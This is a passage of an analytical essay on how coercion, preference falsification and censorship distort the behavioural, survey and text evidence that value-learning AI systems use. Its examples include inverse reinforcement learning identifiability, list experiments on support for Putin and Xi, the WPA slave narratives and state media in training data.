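Threats are in one respect easier to deal with than irrationality, because they often leave evidence outside the behavior they influence, such as laws, court files and the accounts of people who were fired. There is no comparable record of a person's planner, the process that turns their values into actions. But the evidence of threats has limited use, because people respond to the penalties they believe in, which may differ from the documented ones.

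Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, show how much uncertainty an AI system's beliefs can add to predictions of what it will do. Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments for a disease that blood pressure also affects. Observers know its goal, and the AI knows exactly how each treatment works in ordinary patients. It then has to treat patients whose blood pressure a second drug has fixed at one level. Bellot and colleagues construct two sets of beliefs that agree about every ordinary patient but favor opposite treatments for the new ones. The AI's earlier behavior only narrows the advantage it could expect from the second treatment a little, from between −1 and 1 to between −0.4 and 0.8. Similarly, the behavior of a person who has always lived under a threat may reveal little about what they expect life to be like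 without it.

### Wrong models of the person

In practice, analysts make the assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann call for, usually by choosing a standard behavioral model. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) point out that every such model will be wrong to some degree, because a complete account of how preferences produce behavior would answer many of the main questions in psychology and AI. This problem is manageable if a slightly wrong model leads to a slightly wrong reward function, but it may be insurmountable in practice if small errors in the model can make the reward function very wrong. Skalse and Abate derive exact conditions for how far a person's behavior may depart from each standard model before the inference fails.

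In the farmhand example, a small error in the discount factor causes a large error in the inferred value of a year in town. Suppose an analyst knows that moving costs the farmhand 9 and that he finds it only just worthwhile. With the correct discount factor of 0.9, the analyst concludes that a year in town is worth 1. With a discount factor of 0.99, which is only a tenth too high, the future years count for 99 times the value of one year, so the analyst concludes that each is worth about 0.09, which is too low by a factor of 11.

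Researchers have tried to make the models more realistic by accounting for risk aversion, or for people's tendency to discount the near future more steeply than the distant future. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models caused large errors in the inferred rewards, and better models reduced them. Others have tried to learn the model from data, with considerable practical difficulty. Errors in the inferred rewards matter a great deal to someone who wants to know what people prefer, but not much to an engineer who only wants a machine to copy what they do, since a false reward function can still produce a good copy.

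A good fit doesn't show that the model is right. As *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* notes, the standard model can perfectly explain any pattern of behavior in which every action has some chance of being taken. It could therefore fit the records of a labor camp even if it left out the guards' influence on the prisoners' behavior, and the analyst couldn't detect the omission from the fit alone.

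### The same preferences in different conditions

The main remedy is to observe the same preferences in more than one environment. Cao and colleagues prove that two can be enough. From behavior in the first environment, the analyst can write the reward function as a known part plus an unknown part that depends on v₁(s), the total value of being in each state. The second environment gives another expression with its own unknown values, v₂(s). If the reward function is the same in both, the two expressions must be equal for every state and action:

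log π₁(a | s) + v₁(s) − γ₁ · E₁[v₁(s′)] = log π₂(a | s) + v₂(s) − γ₂ · E₂[v₂(s′)].

π is the probability that the person takes the action, E is again the average over possible next states, and the subscripts mark the environment. The formula sets β to 1. With 10 states and 3 actions, the formula gives 30 equations for 20 unknown values. If the environments differ enough, the equations have at most one solution, apart from a constant added to every reward. Sometimes it is enough to observe two people in the same environment who discount the future differently.

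*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives a test that a computer can run to check whether environments are "different enough." The analyst arranges the equations in a matrix and calculates its rank, which is the number of independent equations. The reward function is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the rank is one less than the number of unknowns, so the rank must be 19 in this example.

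The theorem assumes the analyst already knows both discount factors, how random people's choices are, and how likely each action is to lead to each state in each environment. For example, if being arrested is one of the states, the analyst has to know how likely each action is to lead to arrest, and can then infer how much people dislike it. The environments should also differ widely, because when they are nearly the same, small errors in the estimated probabilities become large errors in the inferred rewards.

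Most importantly, the two reward functions must be the same. The analyst can use the theorem to partially check this, because there are more equations than unknowns and they may have no solution. If they have none, at least one assumption is false, but the analyst can't tell which one.

Some preferences stay hidden however many environments the analyst observes. Rolland and colleagues prove that this happens whenever some feature of the world changes in a way that people's actions don't affect, such as the weather. A farmer's choices may show how she prefers to work in the rain, but they can't show how much happier she would be if it rained less, because she can't change how often it rains. Similarly, when people can neither influence nor escape their government, their behavior may reveal how they cope with its rules but not how strongly they would prefer to live without it.

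### Two factories

The rally example needs a slightly different version of this method, because the analyst doesn't know the penalty. Suppose there is a second factory, which punishes absence in the same way but has half as many inspectors, so the expected penalty is half as large. Its workers have the same preferences as those in the first factory. They attend 62 percent of the rallies, which gives log-odds of 0.5, compared with 2 in the first factory. The analyst now has two equations:

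preference + penalty = 2

preference + ½ · penalty = 0.5

Subtracting the second from the first gives 1.5 for half the penalty, so the full penalty is 3 and the preference for attending is −1. Workers in both factories attend most of the rallies, but the analyst can correctly conclude that they would rather stay home.

The estimated preference depends heavily on the ratio of the penalties. If the second factory's penalty were really a quarter of the first's, the same attendance figures would mean a penalty of 2 and workers who don't care either way. The ratio also determines how much a sampling error changes the estimate. An error of 0.1 in the second factory's log-odds changes the estimated preference by 0.2 when its penalty is half the first's, but by 1 when its penalty is nine-tenths of the first's, which is enough to make reluctant workers look indifferent.

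An analyst who doesn't know the ratio can work with ranges. If the first factory's penalty is between 2.5 and 4, the preference is between −2 and −0.5. If the second factory's is between 0.5 and 2, the preference is between −1.5 and 0. Only values from −1.5 to −0.5 satisfy both. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, use similar reasoning for people who perform a task imperfectly. They start with a stated limit on how far each person falls short of the best possible performance, keep only the reward functions consistent with every limit, and show that adding people can never widen the set. However, if one of the limits is too strict, the method may exclude the true reward function. And unless the analyst adds a further requirement, the set will always include a reward function that gives every action the same score, because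 under that function no one falls short of the best possible performance.

The two-factory method fails if working under the stricter regime has changed what workers want. Suppose the true penalties are only 1 and 0.5, but workers in the first factory have come to like rallies by 1, while those in the second don't care about them. The log-odds are then 1 + 1 = 2 and 0 + 0.5 = 0.5, exactly as before. The analyst would again conclude that everyone dislikes rallies by 1, and would be wrong about both factories. There are now three unknowns, two preferences and a penalty, but still only two equations. (The same thing could happen without anyone changing their mind, if workers who hated rallies had left the stricter factory.)

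If preferences are the same everywhere, workers at a third factory with no penalty should have log-odds of −1 and attend 27 percent of the rallies. Any other figure would show that something in the analysis was wrong. But the expected figure wouldn't prove that preferences are the same. If the threat makes workers like rallies more in proportion to its size, the preferences in the three factories could be 1, 0 and −1, and attendance at all three would still match the analyst's predictions. The estimate of −1 would then be right only for the unthreatened workers. Attendance figures can't rule this out, so the analyst needs other evidence on whether regimes change preferences.

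### A test with language models

Preference and penalty are hard to separate because they push behavior in the same direction. Language models face a similar problem when a value always appears with a superficial feature. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient who keeps choosing family doctors who take time to explain the options. An AI assistant could conclude that she values having a say in her treatment, or that she likes family doctors.

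The benchmark first pairs a value with a superficial preference in a user's choices, then separates them. A model reads 5, 20 or 40 examples of the user choosing between two AI tools. The user might always choose a tool that avoids harm and uses formal language over one that is fair and uses informal language. The model then predicts whether the user would choose an informal tool that avoids harm or a formal one that is fair. The researchers count how often its prediction follows the value rather than the style. The benchmark covers 11 values, including justice, tradition and keeping promises, and 20 superficial preferences, in settings such as health care, finance and law.

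Nine models followed the value in 30 percent of about 105,000 answers, compared with the 50 percent expected from random guessing. Rates for individual models ranged from 23 to 40 percent. More examples made almost no difference, and larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones overall. The choice of value mattered more, with models following tradition 51 percent of the time and universalism, a concern for the welfare of everyone, 42 percent.

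In the examples, the value and the style predicted the user's choices equally well. The models also never saw the user choose between an option that fit the value and one that fit the style, which is the kind of evidence the second factory provides for the rally. The 30 percent figure is therefore best understood as a measure of which explanation models default to when the evidence supports both equally. They mostly defaulted to the superficial one, but this doesn't mean that they were wrong 70 percent of the time.

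The result of a follow-up experiment is harder to excuse because the researchers explicitly told the models to go by the underlying value, and the rate still rose only to 33 percent. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered it to 25 percent, apparently because they often focused on the superficial features. Yet the models did well on a separate task in which the researchers told them which values the options expressed. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that the models' difficulty is in inferring the value behind a series of choices.

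None of the benchmark's features was a threat, so it provides only indirect evidence about how models would interpret coerced behavior. It also tested models well behind those of late 2026, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3, and newer ones may do better.

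## When people misstate what they want

If behavior can't separate what people want from what they fear, asking them won't help when honest answers can also be punished. The factory can punish a worker for saying they would rather stay home from the rallies as easily as for missing one, so a survey is no better than the attendance sheets. The economist Timur Kuran named this problem preference falsification in 1987 and worked out its consequences in a 1995 book, *Private Truths, Public Lies*.

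### Kuran's model

In Kuran's model, a person deciding what to say in public considers three kinds of payoff. The intrinsic payoff comes from the policy or government that society ends up with. The reputational payoff comes from how other people reward or punish her for the view she expresses, and depends on how many people are on each side. The expressive payoff comes from being honest. She feels resentment and humiliation when she misrepresents herself, and feels worse the further her words are from her real opinion.

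Suppose a teacher privately wants a new government. Nothing she says will change who governs, so her intrinsic payoff is the same whether she praises the government or criticizes it. If she praises it, she gains 3 in reputation and loses 2 in self-respect, for a total of 1. If she criticizes it, she loses 4 in reputation and no self-respect, so she praises it. If half her colleagues became critics, she might gain no reputation from praise and lose only 1 from criticism. Praise would then total −2 and criticism −1, so she would criticize the government, although her opinion of it hadn't changed.

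Her praise also adds to the pressure on her colleagues. Many cautious people can therefore create an apparent public opinion that hardly any of them holds. There is some evidence that apparent popularity reinforces itself in this way. In four Russian surveys, *Endogenous Popularity* (2024) found that information about President Vladimir Putin's popularity could change respondents' own support for him.

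The model also explains why a government can look secure until it falls. Imagine an office of ten people who all dislike the government. One criticizes it whatever the others do. Two more would join once two people had spoken, and the other seven are waiting for 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 people. Only the first person speaks, so the government appears to have 90 percent support. Then one of the two who were waiting for two critics becomes slightly bolder and speaks after only one. There are now enough critics for the third person to join, then the fourth, and soon all ten are critics.

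Someone who knew everyone's private opinions would have found unanimous dislike both before and after the collapse. Predicting the collapse would also have required knowing how many others each person needed to see protesting before joining them. Kuran published this explanation of surprise revolutions in April 1989, using France, Russia and Iran as examples, and the Berlin Wall fell that November. A value learner has an easier task than someone predicting revolutions, because it needs to know only people's private opinions. But it can't assume that people become honest once a government falls. As Kuran points out, people who were content with the old order then have a reason to say they always opposed it.

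Falsification is narrower than lying. A doctor who hides a grim diagnosis from a dying patient misstates a fact, not a preference. A shopper who pretends not to care about a carpet conceals a preference, but he does it to get a lower price, and nobody would punish him for admitting that he likes it. Politeness is a borderline case. A guest who praises a dry cake is responding to social pressure, but hosts expect such praise and discount it, so it misleads hardly anyone. A person who stays silent is censoring herself, which leaves her preference unrecorded but doesn't misstate it. Someone who has come to believe what she once pretended to believe is no longer falsifying.

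### List experiments

Political scientists can ask sensitive questions without making people reveal their own view. They show a random half of their sample three harmless statements and ask how many each person agrees with, but not which ones. The other half sees the same three plus a fourth, such as "I support the president." Suppose the first group agrees with 2.1 statements on average and the second with 2.7. Random assignment makes the groups alike, so the extra 0.6 should come from the fourth statement, which means 60 percent support the president. If 85 percent say so when asked directly, estimated falsification is 25 percentage points.

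This works only if people count honestly, including the sensitive statement, and if adding that statement doesn't change how they count the others. The count also has to hide their view. Someone who agrees with none of the four statements must answer "zero," which reveals that they don't support the president. Researchers therefore choose harmless statements so that most people will agree with some but not all of them. Statements that nobody can check work better. An interviewer might know whether a man goes to a match every week, but not whether he considers himself a sports fan.

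The protection makes the results much less precise. If people's counts typically differ from the average by about 1, a list experiment with 800 people in each group has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way, compared with about 2 for a direct question to the same 1,600 people. Because a list experiment doesn't reveal any individual's answer, it can correct a country's total but not any one person's response.

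### Putin's popularity

In early 2015, polls put Putin's approval above 85 percent. *Is Putin's popularity real?* (Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues, 2017) tested this figure with lists of politicians. One group saw the names of three party leaders and said how many they supported, which averaged 1.11. A second group, whose list also included Putin, averaged 1.92. The difference implies 81 percent support for Putin, compared with 86 percent when people were asked directly, and that gap could easily be due to chance.

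The researchers also ran a placebo test with Fidel Castro, whom Russians had no obvious reason to be careful about. The list estimate of his support was 9 points below the direct figure of 60 percent. This suggested artificial deflation, a tendency for respondents to count fewer items as a list gets longer, even when none is sensitive.

Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues repeated the experiments between November 2020 and June 2022 (*Is Putin's popularity (still) real?*, 2023). During that period, the Russian government arrested the opposition leader Alexei Navalny, detained many protesters and, in February 2022, began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The gaps for Putin were much larger than before, but so were those for the placebo figures, who included the former Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev and Pavel Grudinin, a businessman who had run for president as a Communist.

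| Person and date | Support when asked directly | Support estimated from lists | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putin, January 2015 | 86% | 81% | 5 |
| Navalny, March 2021 | 22% | 23% | −1 |
| Castro, March 2021 | 56% | 34% | 22 |
| Grudinin, June 2021 | 30% | 18% | 12 |
| Brezhnev, June 2021 | 61% | 39% | 22 |
| Putin, June 2021 | 69% | 46–48% | 21–23 |
| Castro, June 2022 | 54% | 40% | 14 |
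| Putin, June 2022 | 84% | 63% | 21 |

In June 2021 the gap for Brezhnev, who died in 1982, was about as large as the gap for Putin. Without the placebos, the researchers might have concluded that a fifth of Russians were pretending to support Putin. If fear explained the whole gap, Russians must also have been afraid to admit disliking Brezhnev and Castro, yet have answered freely about Navalny just after his arrest. Frye and colleagues find it more plausible that the lists understated everyone's support and that Putin was roughly as popular as the polls suggested. Lists of statements instead of politicians had the same problem, with gaps of 29 points for Putin and 31 for Castro.

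The Navalny result also complicates this explanation. If lists deflate support, his true support was higher than people admitted. If lists didn't deflate his support, then deflation varies between politicians, and subtracting Brezhnev's gap from Putin's isn't a valid correction. In that case, Frye and colleagues say, these experiments can't establish how popular anyone is. The method also can't measure the views of people who refuse the whole interview, and only about half of those the pollsters approached agreed to take part.

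This uncertainty affects research on other countries. Blair, Coppock and Moor reviewed many list experiments in 2020 and found that people overstate their support for authoritarian governments by 14 points on average. The Russian placebo gaps in 2021 and 2022 ranged from 12 to 31 points, so deflation alone could produce an average of that size.

### Trust in the Chinese government

Support is even higher in Chinese surveys. In 2018, 94.6 percent of Chinese respondents to the World Values Survey (WVS) said they trusted the national government "a great deal" or "quite a lot."

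Carter, Carter and Schick surveyed about 2,000 people in China online in June 2020 and about 2,000 others that November. In June, 94 percent said directly that they supported President Xi Jinping, but his estimated support from the lists was between 65 and 70 percent. More than 85 percent agreed directly that China's system of government is best, compared with just over 50 percent on the lists. When asked directly, 64 percent said they wouldn't join a protest against the government, and 8 percent of those, or about 5 percent of all respondents, gave fear as the reason. On the lists, nearly 40 percent indicated that fear kept them from protesting. The researchers regard their estimates of support as upper limits, since people who worry about online surveillance may not trust a list either.

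One study of China describes falsification there as nearly three times as common as in Russia, but that comparison uses Russian results from 2015. The gaps found later in Russia overlap with those found in China. The protest result is harder to dismiss, because deflation lowers list estimates and this estimate rose. Careless answers might account for part of the rise, since random errors can push a low figure up toward 50 percent.

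In *Making the List*, Nicholson and Huang (2022) found smaller gaps in a 2018 online survey of 1,602 people. Their harmless list asked people how many of four groups they trusted: neighbors, schoolmates or colleagues, drug users, and the police. When the central government was added to the list, the change in the average count implied that 76.7 percent trusted it, compared with 90.4 percent who said so when asked directly. For local government, the figures were 67 and 72.3 percent.

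Nicholson and Huang also asked about China's decision weeks earlier to remove the presidential term limit. When asked directly, 59.6 percent of those who gave an opinion supported it. The list estimate was 22.6 points lower, at about 37 percent, though the margin of error was too wide to rule out a majority. The larger gap fits Kuran's model, since opposing a specific decision by the country's leader is presumably riskier than expressing doubts about the county government. Nicholson and Huang also take it as a sign that the list lets people criticize, which makes the majority's trust in the government more believable.

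Fear may not be the only reason people in China overstate their trust in the central government. People who habitually adjust their behavior to impress others overstated their trust more than people who don't. This suggests that saying one trusts the central government is partly a matter of good manners.

Other researchers have found much less concealment. In 2012 and 2013 Wenfang Tang included a list experiment in the Chinese part of the World Values Survey and found a gap of only 4 points. Of these studies of trust in the government, only his had a nationally representative sample. But his interviewers met people face to face, and Carter, Carter and Schick object that some of his statements were easy to check and that respondents sometimes count on their fingers.

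Shen and Truex (2020), in *In Search of Self-Censorship*, looked for signs of fear by comparing how often people in each country declined to answer World Values Survey questions about the government, democracy and human rights with how often they declined harmless ones. People declined the sensitive questions more often, by an average of 2.2 percentage points in autocracies and 1.4 in full democracies. The gap in most autocracies, including Singapore, Kuwait and Zimbabwe, was similar to that in democracies, but China had some of the largest gaps. They also cite experiments in which Chinese respondents didn't give more politically correct answers after hearing that the Communist Party was connected with the survey.

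However, declining to answer is a poor guide to falsification, because a frightened person may praise the government instead of skipping the question. In *The shadow of social desirability bias*, Li, Lü and colleagues (2026) reviewed studies of Chinese surveys and found that better-educated and richer people were less likely to skip sensitive questions but more likely to falsify their answers. Some people who skip sensitive questions may not know what to say. The WVS also has no data from countries with the harshest governments, such as North Korea under Kim Jong Il, because they don't let pollsters in.

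*Revealed and Concealed Repression* (2025) notes that falsification may be more limited than scholars assumed, and that direct questions may sometimes work better than lists. It cites Shen and Truex and the later Russian experiments as evidence, so it adds little independent support. Perhaps the best evidence for falsification comes from Jiang and Yang (2015), who used combinations of survey questions rather than lists to estimate both expressed and actual support for the government. The 2006 national survey they used happened to coincide with a purge of officials in Shanghai. After the purge, expressed support in Shanghai rose sharply while estimated actual support fell, which is hard to explain unless some people were pretending.

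Even the studies that find a lot of concealment find majority support for the central government. Hickel's *Support for government in China* lists four such studies from 2018 to 2024, which estimate trust in or support for the national government or its leaders at 62 to 77 percent. The dispute is mostly about the rest of the population, which could be as small as 12 percent, by Tang's list estimate, or as large as 38 percent.

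### Surveys as targets for AI models

AI researchers use the WVS because people in more than 120 societies have answered similar questions for it, and because language models are culturally biased. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, a 2026 paper on reducing this bias, cites a finding by Tao and colleagues that five GPT models expressed values close to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries, whatever culture the prompt specified. Researchers often respond by scoring models on how well they match each country's survey answers, or by fine-tuning them (training them further) on those answers.

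Some of the surveys used to compare language models with human opinion include autocracies. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) tested models on questions from the World Values Survey (WVS) and reported that they matched opinion well in only a few countries. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) gave 101 WVS questions to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two other models, and checked whether naming a country moved their answers toward that country's. The 13 countries included China, Russia, Egypt and Jordan. On a question about trust in the government, a model that correctly guessed what Chinese people privately think would lose points if they had told the interviewer something else.

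Whether this is a mistake depends on what the model is for. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, studied models that stand in for survey respondents. For that purpose, the right target is the answer a person would give an interviewer, even if it is false. Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, instead measure how faithfully a model reproduces a population's values, and they give the human answers a perfect score of 100. Their 14 countries include China, Russia, Tajikistan and Jordan, so a model with a perfect score would have learned the respondents' caution along with their values.

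Fine-tuning can make this worse. Ziaei trained models on 100,000 WVS answers from 12 countries, including China and Ethiopia, to predict each respondent's answer from a description of about 60 words. Ziaei calls the respondent's actual reply the "ground-truth" answer. The best model was right 57.9 percent of the time on six new questions, one of them about confidence in the government. Predicting each country's most common answer for everyone would have scored 63.2 percent. Training of this kind therefore rewards a model for predicting the majority's answer, and the best model's answers varied only half as much as the real ones. Answers also varied less in the six models that Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned. People chose 3.6 different options per question on average, while the models' answers covered between 1.1 and 1.7.

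Suppose 25 of every 100 people privately distrust their government, but 15 of them, out of caution, tell the interviewer that they trust it. The survey records only 10 people who distrust it. A model fine-tuned to predict each person's answer will do best by predicting "trust" for nearly everyone, so it will miss most of those 10 too. The effect would vary by country, since Ziaei's best model kept 60 percent of the spread in answers in China but only 16 percent in Ethiopia and 11 percent in Nigeria.

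Models also learn how people's answers vary with their circumstances, and falsification can distort those patterns too. Li and colleagues compared two national surveys in China, one with a direct question about trust in local officials and the other with a list experiment. People who benefited from expanded social welfare seemed to trust officials more when asked directly, but in the list experiment the link disappeared or even reversed. Nicholson and Huang found that people with high incomes overstated their trust in the government but people with low incomes didn't. A model that learned from the direct answers would overestimate the effect of money on trust.

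AI researchers have started to address related problems. *Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data* (2026) points out that WVS answers are highly sensitive and protects them during training. This could stop someone from extracting a respondent's answer from the finished model, but it happens years after the interview, so it can't make the respondent feel safe with the interviewer. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025) tries to make simulated respondents less likely to give the socially approved answer, but its tests use American and European surveys. Ziaei lists many limitations, such as the small number of questions and the use of English prompts, but does not mention that respondents may have misreported their views.

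The problem is probably worst for questions about the government, which are a small part of the WVS. The survey also covers family, work and trust in neighbors, and few governments care what people say about their neighbors. But families and religious communities can also punish people, and list experiments about political leaders don't measure how much that pressure affects answers on other topics.

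### Can people hide their preferences from themselves?

List experiments assume that people know what they think and are only afraid to say it. Jessica Taylor, who has worked as an AI alignment researcher, argues that people often respond to a threat by hiding the threat, sometimes from themselves. Her example is the end of George Orwell's *1984*, when the hero, after being tortured, says that he loves Big Brother. If she is right that nothing he says after that is credible evidence of what he wants, promising him anonymity wouldn't help.

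Taylor thinks that many people deeply falsify their preferences. Her examples are that people say they don't mind which restaurant they go to, even when the restaurants are very different, that they say they want things but never find the motivation to pursue them, and that adults express values more specific to their culture than children do. These examples are weak evidence, since each has a more ordinary explanation. Some people really don't mind where they eat, and adults have learned things that children haven't. She also cites estimates that most adults, or as many as 80 percent, live this way, but these are other writers' impressions, not measurements. She concludes that people who deeply falsify their preferences probably can't build an aligned AI, because the project has to start from something that at least one person really wants.

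The blogger Benquo argues that when a group punishes a desire, people can come to sincerely profess the opposite desire. He calls this preference inversion. He starts from low-ranking male chimpanzees, which hide their erections when a dominant male appears, and argues that humans can go further and disown the desire itself. He uses this to explain why some people believe that sex outside marriage is wrong, have it anyway and then regret it. He calls the preferences people had before such pressure intrinsic, and thinks that people would generally prefer, on reflection, to satisfy them.

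A commenter objected that these supposedly intrinsic preferences may just be less reflective ones. Adults pressure children to eat fewer sweets, and children feel coerced. But when the commenter decided to eat as many sweets as they wanted, they found they liked them only in small amounts, which was what adults had been urging all along. On this view, people can regret sex without having an inverted preference, because people make mistakes about complicated things even when others do their best to guide them. The commenter also doubted that anyone can say which influences are external. A father's shouting, a boss's warning and a doctor's report about a failing liver might all stop a man from drinking, and he might later agree with all three.

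Benquo replied that moral warnings about sweets help create the craving they are supposed to prevent. His toddler, whom he had tried not to burden with such warnings, often left sweets unfinished. But he accepted that some social pressure passes on wisdom. To identify it, he suggested asking whether the pressure helps people achieve their other goals or leaves them in lasting conflict with themselves, and whether people who fully accept the rule live better. The commenter answered that the same rule can affect people differently. One person from a strict Christian home may marry as a virgin and be happy, while another from a less strict home may have sex before marriage and feel bad about it.

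The objection matters for value learning because it undermines the most obvious test for an inverted preference: removing the pressure and seeing whether the old desire returns. A child whose parents leave the room may also go back to the sweets, so the test can't distinguish an inverted preference from good advice the child hasn't yet accepted. Benquo's questions are more useful because they concern how a whole life goes, so they could reveal, for example, shame about sex that continues into marriage, where the rule no longer forbids sex. But they require a standard for a good life, which is part of what a value learner is supposed to find out.

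More sophisticated measurements have the same difficulty. Some researchers time how quickly people associate the word "government" with good or bad words, hoping to detect attitudes that people wouldn't admit to. Carter, Carter and Schick warn that a fast, positive response could mean that a person has absorbed the threat, not that they support the government. Once people fully absorb a preference, it becomes their private preference, and they would sincerely report it even in a perfectly anonymous survey. Anyone who wants to discount it has to argue from how it was formed, as philosophers do about adaptive preferences.

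## Text written and selected under political control

People decided for themselves whether to write most of the text that language models learn from, whereas a pollster puts the same questions to everyone in a sample. Someone else often decided whether the text stayed online. A collection of such text can therefore misrepresent opinion even if every sentence in it is sincere.

### From opinion to record

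The amount of text a group leaves behind depends on its size and on two further chances:

surviving texts = people in the group × chance that each one writes × chance that the text survives.

Suppose a town has 600 critics of the government and 400 supporters. Critics are nervous, so only 10 percent of them post their opinion online, and censors delete half of those posts. Thirty percent of supporters post theirs, and censors delete none of those posts.

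| | Critics | Supporters |
|---|---|---|
| People | 600 | 400 |
| Posts written | 60 | 120 |
| Posts that survive | 30 | 120 |

Thirty of the 150 surviving posts criticize the government. An analyst who treated all 150 as a fair sample would conclude that 20 percent of the town opposes the government, when 60 percent does.

An analyst who knows the rates can correct the figure by reweighting. Each critic had a 5 percent chance of leaving a post, so each critical post stands for 20 critics. Each supporter had a 30 percent chance, so each supportive post stands for 3⅓ supporters. The 30 critical posts represent 600 people and the 120 supportive posts represent 400, which again puts critics at 60 percent.

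The analyst needs only the ratio between the two chances, which is 6 here, to get the percentage right, but the answer is sensitive to that ratio. Someone who knew how often each side posts but didn't know about the deletions would use 3 and get 43 percent. Someone who overestimated the deletions and used 12 would get 75 percent. Researchers can measure deletions by saving posts as they appear and checking later which ones are gone. Self-censorship is harder to measure because the posts were never written.

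Reweighting fails completely if critics never post, because zero posts multiplied by any weight is still zero. The record then consists of 120 supportive posts, and it would look the same whether the town had no critics or 6,000. An analyst with a census might learn that 600 residents are unaccounted for, but not whether they dislike the government or have no interest in politics. Reweighting does almost as badly when critics rarely post. If each of the 600 critics had a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaving a post, they would leave none at all more than half the time, and a single post would count for 1,000 people.

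Reweighting also assumes that critics who post want the same things as critics who don't. If the censors delete complaints about the president but allow complaints about potholes, the analyst could get the number of critics right and still conclude that all 600 are upset about the roads.

Some praise of the government may come from critics who are falsifying their preferences, and some from the government itself. If a ministry writes one article and 50 local websites print it, adding those copies to a record of 150 texts lowers the critical share from 20 to 15 percent, although nobody's opinion has changed. Reweighting can't correct for this because the copies don't represent individual people's opinions, so the analyst has to find and remove them.

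### Interviews with formerly enslaved people

One American archive shows both kinds of selection. From 1936 to 1938 the Federal Writers' Project, a government program that gave work to unemployed writers, interviewed people who had been enslaved before the Civil War. *WPA Slave Narratives*, an article by the historian Neil McMillen on Mississippi History Now, counts about 3,500 interviews, or roughly 2 percent of the survivors. Their average age was 85, and most had known slavery only as children or young people.

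The former slaves had good reasons to be careful with their interviewers. Nearly all the interviewers were white Southerners, and some came from families that had owned slaves, as the Library of Congress explains in *The Limitations of the Slave Narrative Collection*. The former slaves lived under segregation, and many were desperately poor and hoped the interviewer could help them. In Charleston, Susan Hamlin took an interviewer for a welfare official, and the interviewer admitted leaving her with that impression in an account published by the website History Matters. In Mississippi, Liza McGhee was afraid that white people were planning to enslave her again, and said she didn't want to say anything that would help them do it.

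Taking such interviews at face value can lead to absurd conclusions. The Library of Congress cites a 1998 newspaper report about a community college course in North Carolina taught by members of the Sons of Confederate Veterans. The instructors claimed that 70 percent of slaves had been satisfied with their lives, based on these interviews.

Some of the interviewers were Black, so answers given to Black and white interviewers can be compared. The historian Paul Escott read 2,358 interviews and recorded what people said about their food, their former masters and many other subjects. White interviewers had conducted about 1,900 of them. Kambhampati (2018) later counted words in 1,463 interviews for which the interviewer's race was known, for a Yale undergraduate thesis titled *I ain't tellin' white folks nuthin*. Black interviewers had conducted 286 of these.

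| | White interviewer | Black interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Escott: described their food as good | 72% | 46% |
| Escott: unfavorable toward former master | 26% | 39% |
| Kambhampati: mentions of whipping per interview | 0.41 | 1.15 |
| Kambhampati: "beat" or "hurt" | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| Kambhampati: slave patrols | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| Kambhampati: the Ku Klux Klan | 0.37 | 0.72 |
| Kambhampati: "happy" | 0.17 | 0.12 |

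The difference for "happy" could be due to chance. The other differences probably aren't, but candor isn't the only possible explanation. Interviews by Black interviewers were longer, averaging 1,021 words compared with 741. Kambhampati describes the word counts as adjusted for length, but they multiply out to whole numbers of mentions (480 and 330 for whipping), so they appear to be unadjusted. Dividing by the average length reduces the gap for whipping from 2.8 times to about 2 times, and the gap for "beat" and "hurt" to about 1.2 times. The interviews by Black interviewers may have been longer because people talked more freely, or because white interviewers wrote less down.

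Black interviewers conducted 46 of the 50 usable interviews in Florida and none of the 177 in North Carolina, so a difference between states could also look like a difference between interviewers. Kambhampati repeated the count within Arkansas, where the gap for whipping was even larger, at 2.46 mentions compared with 0.29. Differences between states can't explain that gap, though individual interviewers may still have asked different questions.

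The two sets of interviews resemble the two factories with different penalties, but there is no third set from people who felt no pressure. Black interviewers were also working for a government project, in the same segregated towns. The 39 percent who criticized their former masters to a Black interviewer may therefore be closer to the share who privately held critical views, but not equal to it. The distortion also varies by subject. Herman Lantz found no sign that the interviewer's race affected the overall picture of family relationships in the interviews.

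Candid answers could mislead too. Jerry Cook, who was 84 and disabled and had lost his savings when the banks failed, told his interviewer that he appreciated freedom but was having a harder time than in slavery, when there had been plenty to eat. An analyst who coded this as a preference for slavery would have missed that he was comparing slavery with going hungry during the Depression.

Officials then chose which interviews to send to Washington. According to McMillen, some people in Mississippi spoke so bluntly about cruelty that state officials broke the project's rules and withheld their interviews. An article in Facing South recounts that the Library of Congress microfilm contained only 174 pages from Mississippi. The historian George Rawick argued that there must have been many more, and in the 1970s researchers found thousands of pages in the state archives. Rawick also compared early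 drafts of Texas interviews with the versions sent to Washington, and found that most of the deleted material went against white ideas about race relations. Researchers could measure both kinds of editing only because the drafts and the missing pages survived.

### State-coordinated news in training data

Researchers can look in language models' training data for text that a government wrote, although the data has no interviewers whose identities they can compare. Waight, Yang and colleagues looked for Chinese government text in *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, May 2026), then tested whether such text affects what models say. They call this text state-coordinated media, meaning news text that a government scripted or curated, regardless of where someone later republishes it.

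The study compared two collections of articles with about 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, a public training dataset built from Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages. The first collection was 530,694 newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 that earlier research had traced to scripts issued by the central government. The second was 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches President Xi Jinping's political thought. Two documents counted as a match if they shared enough five-word sequences. Two research assistants read pairs just above the cutoff and judged that 86 and 95 percent of them, respectively, involved copying.

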